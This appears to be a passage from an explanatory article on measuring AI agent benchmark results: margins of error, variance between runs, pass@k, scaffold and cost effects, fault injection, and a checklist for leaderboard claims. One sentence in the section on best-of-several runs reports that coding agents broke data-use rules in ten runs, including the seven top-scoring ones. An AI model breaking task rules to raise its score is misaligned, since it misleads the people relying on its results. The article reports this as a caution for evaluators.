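The two success rates alone couldn't have shown this. If A had solved 80 tasks that B failed, and B had solved 60 that A failed, the scores would still be 82% and 78%. But the margin of error would be 4.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the scores, so B might be the better agent. Readers can't make this comparison when developers publish only a percentage.

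Leaderboards create another problem because readers can compare many pairs of systems at once. The 52 WebArena systems on Steel.dev's list form 1,326 pairs. If all 52 were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still find a statistically significant difference in about 66 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this with Holm's method. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/1,326 to count as significant, the next smallest at most 0.05/1,325, and so on.

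### One run, several runs and several tries

An agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues describe an agent that attempted the same Django task twice with its temperature set to zero. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first put its code in the wrong place and failed, and the second passed.

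Miller separates the two kinds of luck. If $x_i$ is the agent's chance of passing task $i$, the variance of its score is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)+\operatorname{average\ of\ }x_i(1-x_i)}{n}.$$

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from the agent's inconsistency between runs. Averaging over $K$ runs of the benchmark divides only the second term by $K$.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran one of their agents, the model Devstral-2 in a scaffold called nano-agent, ten times. It averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. By Miller's formula, a single run has a margin of error of 4.2 points, and averaging over an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to about 3.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just 500 tasks.

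Repeated runs are more valuable for comparing two agents on the same tasks, because much of the luck in the choice of tasks then cancels out. For a true gap of $d$ points and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the number of runs each agent needs is about

$$\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2},$$

where 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With the median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes nine runs per agent and a 1-point gap takes 36. Two runs each are enough for a 5-point gap. These numbers are for finding out which agent is better on the same 500 tasks, and a claim about other tasks still needs the margin from the previous section.

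Researchers who set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation may also change how well the agent performs. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

Some developers allow an agent several tries at each task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent passed a task in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimates for that task are

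$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

If an agent passes a task in five of ten runs, two of those runs picked at random have a 78% chance of including at least one success and a 22% chance of both being successes. Averaging each chance over all tasks gives the benchmark's figures.

| Agent | One try | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
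|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of success on each task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five tries and 0.5% all five times. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

Which figure matters depends on how the agent is used. Five tries help a programmer who can tell which patch works, but the benchmark identifies that patch with hidden tests, which the programmer doesn't have. For an agent that works unattended, the share of tasks it passes every time is more relevant. In either case, one agent's result from five tries isn't comparable with another's from one.

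Publishing the best of several complete runs raises a score too. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, the best of five runs will on average be 1.7 points above the agent's mean. Kapoor and colleagues list each agent's best run in their tables, although they could afford only one run of most agents.

The highest-scoring run may have broken the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each pairing of agent and model. Ten of the 312 runs in their main comparison broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores. When three runs of one pairing were compared with three of another, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. This was a single task with a continuous score, so the percentages don't carry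 over to SWE-bench Verified, but they show that three runs aren't always enough to identify the better pairing.

There is less evidence on how much web agents' scores vary between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test on business web applications, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Differences this large on single tasks can average out over hundreds of tasks, so they don't show how much a WebArena score would vary.

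Some leaderboards now require repeated trials. The coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Elsewhere, the main obstacle is money, since some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model to run.

### Is it the model or the scaffold?

By 2024, changing the scaffold had raised GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite from 2.7% to 28.3%. A scaffold can also help one model far more than another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same models in both nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote, and R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model.

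| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Devstral-2's lead | 32.1 points | 0.5 points |

A researcher who used only R2E-Gym would have called the models equal. Each of the four figures is an average of ten runs on SWE-bench Verified, so chance can't explain the change.

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents through 21,730 task attempts on nine benchmarks, using shared software for setup, logging and cost tracking. On Online-Mind2Web, which of two leading models scores higher depends on the scaffold.

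| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models do better with SeeAct and Claude models with Browser-Use. GPT-4.1 was an exception, scoring 30.3% with SeeAct and 36.3% with Browser-Use. It was also the only OpenAI model in the comparison that doesn't reason at length before answering, so the pattern may depend more on whether a model reasons this way than on which company made it.

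On SWE-bench Verified Mini, three models scored lower in a general-purpose scaffold than in SWE-agent, a scaffold made for repairing code. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 46% with its reasoning set to high, and o4-mini fell from 54% to 6% on its low setting. OpenAI's o3 passed 46% of tasks in SWE-agent but none in the general-purpose scaffold, where the run cost $586. The zero probably reflects a poor fit between model and scaffold more than an inability to fix bugs.

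Newer experiments show that changing even one part of a scaffold can affect the success rate. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe a 2026 study in which Lewis changed only how the scaffold managed the model's limited context, and the number of complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They also cite *HarnessTax*, in which seven models ran in three scaffolds and the choice of scaffold affected cost far more than success. Its strongest pairing succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on a SWE-bench Lite sample, which leaves little room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

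A change in the testing setup can raise scores even when the models stay the same. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and ran key models again. It reports that their performance improved significantly. A chart that mixed old and new results would have made this look like progress in the models. Epoch AI's default chart avoids this by including only results from after the upgrade.

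Epoch AI's use of only 484 of the 500 tasks has much less effect. The 16 it leaves out have problems such as tests that need internet access. Without them, GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench team's own leaderboard would change only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The exclusion could raise an agent's score by at most 3.2 points, if the agent failed all 16 and passed every other task.

OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that passes 358 of those 477 scores 75.1%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2%, depending on how many of the other 23 it passes. If a rival's score on all 500 falls within that range, the omitted tasks could determine which agent scores higher.

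Two researchers who report the same model name may have tested different models. Kapoor and colleagues found that the provider Together AI switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 without changing the name that programs use to request it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other providers, could send requests for the same model to copies compressed by different amounts. Some scaffolds also recorded a failure when a provider refused a request because of a rate limit.

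The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that one model is better than another, researchers should run both in the same scaffold, and preferably repeat the comparison in several scaffolds. To show that one scaffold is better than another, they should use the same model in both. A buyer who just wants the best agent can compare pairings of model and scaffold, but won't learn from the result which part to keep when a new model comes out.

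### What a higher score costs

In the Online-Mind2Web results, SeeAct with GPT-5 scored 42.3%, and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4, which cost nine times as much, scored 40.0%. On 300 tasks, that is 127 passes against 120. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the 2.3-point lead is within the margin of error of 7.9 points.

Comparing the agents task by task would narrow the margin of error, but probably not enough. A seven-task lead would be hard to explain by chance only if there were no more than about a dozen of the 300 tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. There were almost certainly many more, since the agents use different models and scaffolds. These results therefore don't show that either agent is more accurate. The difference in cost is much clearer, at $1.35 per passed task for SeeAct and $13.14 for Browser-Use.

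Kapoor and colleagues present such results as a *cost-accuracy frontier*, or Pareto frontier, which connects the agents with the best success rate for a given amount of money. On Online-Mind2Web, only three of the 22 agents are on it.

| Agent on the frontier | Success rate | Cost of 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7% | $5.03 |
| Browser-Use with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | $8.83 |
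| SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.3% | $171.07 |

SeeAct with o4-mini on low reasoning scored 31.7% for $162. No single agent scored as high for less, but this agent isn't on the frontier because a user can mix two agents. Sending a random 95% of tasks to SeeAct with GPT-5 and the other 5% to Browser-Use with Gemini would also cost about $162, with an expected success rate of nearly 42%.

The frontier is uncertain because the scores are. The two Gemini agents are seven tasks apart, and another run might drop one of them from the frontier. Its shape also depends on prices, which here date from September 2025. By then, the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when the frontier was based on dollars, and for three when it was based on tokens.

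The discount for stored text further complicates cost calculations. The leaderboard's costs for SWE-agent are too high because they leave out this discount. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the same job with the same model cost $0.08 with a scaffold called pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Most of the gap came from differences in how much text the provider could reuse.

More reasoning doesn't reliably raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting didn't improve the score in 21 of them. Many of the comparisons rest on single runs, so the study may have missed some small gains.

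### When the website breaks

WebArena's sites run on the researcher's own computers and normally load without trouble. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested what happens when they don't. WAREX is a program that sits between the agent and the website and changes some of the responses, so neither has to be modified. It can delay a page for ten seconds and then show a connection error, return a server error, or hold back the code that makes buttons work, problems a person would usually respond to by reloading the page.

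Kara and colleagues ran SteP, a web agent, with GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks that don't use the map. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

| Condition | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 12.4% | 12.6 |
| Network errors | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| Network errors, told to refresh | 7.1% | 6.4 |
| Server errors | 5.3% | 3.0 |
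| Server errors, told to refresh | 9.0% | 7.8 |

The agent took fewer steps with network errors because it tended to declare tasks impossible straight away, not because it worked more efficiently. This may have helped its score, since an agent that declares every WebArena task impossible passes 4.4% of the full benchmark. Some of the 3.7% could therefore come from tasks that really were impossible, and the agent may have completed very few of the others.

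One extra instruction recovered about two fifths of the loss from network errors and half of the loss from server errors. Kara and colleagues also ran a different agent on WebVoyager, a test that uses live websites. There, the same instruction raised the success rate with network errors from 2% to 41%, almost the normal 42%. Much of the weakness evidently came from the scaffold's instructions, not from GPT-4o.

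The experiment is a stress test and doesn't predict how much success rates would fall in ordinary use. If network errors affected 5% of tasks, SteP's overall rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 12.0%. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may reload pages without being told to. The results do show that agents can differ in how well they handle faults, which a score on fault-free sites doesn't measure. WAREX makes it possible to compare agents under the same faults.

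### Reading a leaderboard claim

Suppose a company announces that NewAgent has set a record on WebArena with 72.0%, ahead of OldAgent's 69.0%. Both agents and all their results are invented. A reader could check the claim in this order:

1. Which version, tasks and checker did each agent have? If the versions differ, the comparison has to wait for a new test. If only the judge differs, for example because one company used the vote of five models described in *Surfer 2*, rescoring the saved runs may be enough. Suppose the version and checker match, but NewAgent's developers left out the 23 tasks that need Wikipedia, as in *Web$hell*. The 72.0% is then 568 passes out of 789. OldAgent passed 552 of the same 789 tasks, or 70.0%, so the lead is 2 points instead of 3.

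2. How many runs were there, and which one did the company publish? NewAgent's developers turn out to have run it five times and chosen the best result. The five runs average 70.9%. OldAgent had only one run, so it needs more as well, and five new ones average 69.4%. The lead is now 1.5 points.

3. What are the results for each task? For every task, the reader subtracts OldAgent's share of passes from NewAgent's, then computes the margin with tasks from the same template grouped together. If the margin is 2.5 points, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 4 points in NewAgent's favour to 1 point in OldAgent's. The company hasn't shown that NewAgent is more accurate.

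4. Which model, scaffold, prompts and step limit did each agent use? The company credits NewAgent's memory system, but NewAgent also has a newer model. The fair test is to put that model into OldAgent's scaffold. If the average is again about 70.9%, there is no sign that the memory system helped. Prompts written for WebArena's particular sites or types of task would be another reason to doubt that the score carries over to other websites.

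5. What did each run cost? If NewAgent costs $0.40 per task and OldAgent costs $1.60, NewAgent may be the better choice after all. At worst it is probably about one point less accurate, for a quarter of the price.

6. What happens when a page fails to load? This matters to someone who wants to use the agent on live websites. If NewAgent stops at the first error page and OldAgent reloads it, the saving may not be worth having, and only a test with the same faults for both agents would show how many tasks are at stake.
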